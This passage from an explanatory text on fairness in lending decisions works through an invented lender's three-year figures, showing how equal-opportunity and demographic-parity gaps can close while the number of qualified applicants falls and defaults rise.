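| Group sizes in proportion to arrivals | Only if it makes them leave | Yes, relative to the other group | No | Why people arrive and leave |
| Chosen long-run state | If the target includes a qualification rate | No | If the target includes a qualification rate | Stable probabilities of moving between scores |
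| Equal mean wealth | Only if it affects wealth | Only if it affects wealth | No | Everyone's wealth and how decisions affect it |

### A three-year report for one lender

A lender can notice a shrinking pool without a new training method by publishing the numerator and denominator of each rate, along with what happened to its borrowers. The table does this for an invented lender whose starting and ending supply and demand come from the earlier worked example.

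| | A, year 1 | A, year 2 | A, year 3 | B, year 1 | B, year 2 | B, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 200 | 170 | 150 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Qualified applicants (demand) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants approved (supply) | 60 | 56 | 48 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Benefit rate under equal opportunity | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loans made | 70 | 78 | 78 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
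| Approval rate among all applicants | 35% | 46% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Loans that ended in default | 10 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean score of everyone who applied in year 1 | 620 | 612 | 603 | 700 | 702 | 704 |

The two approval rates show steady progress. By year 3 the gap is zero under equal opportunity and about one percentage point under demographic parity, and Group A gets more loans than it did in year 1. But the number of qualified applicants has fallen by 40%, and defaults have tripled. A floor of 95 qualified applicants a year would have flagged the decline in year 2, when the gap had just halved.

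The rows also help explain the fall in qualified applicants. In year 1, half of group A's applicants were qualified. If that share had held, 75 of the 150 applicants in year 3 would have been qualified, so fewer applications account for 25 of the drop of 40 and lower creditworthiness for the other 15. (Starting with the change in creditworthiness instead gives 20 and 20.) Lending more cautiously would address the decline in creditworthiness but not the fall in applications.

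The last row covers the same people for three years, whether or not they apply again, so departures can't improve the average. This average falls by 17 points in group A and rises by 4 in group B. Comparing application numbers with those of similar lenders nearby, as investigators do in redlining cases, would help show whether group A's applicants had gone elsewhere or stopped looking for credit.

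The demand row needs a margin of error. The lender knows that 48 of its borrowers from group A repaid in year 3, but it has to estimate how many of the 72 people it refused would have repaid. The table uses an estimate of 12. If the true number were 30, demand would be 78 and the benefit rate 0.62, so the group would have lost fewer qualified applicants than the table shows, and the gap would barely have narrowed since year 1.
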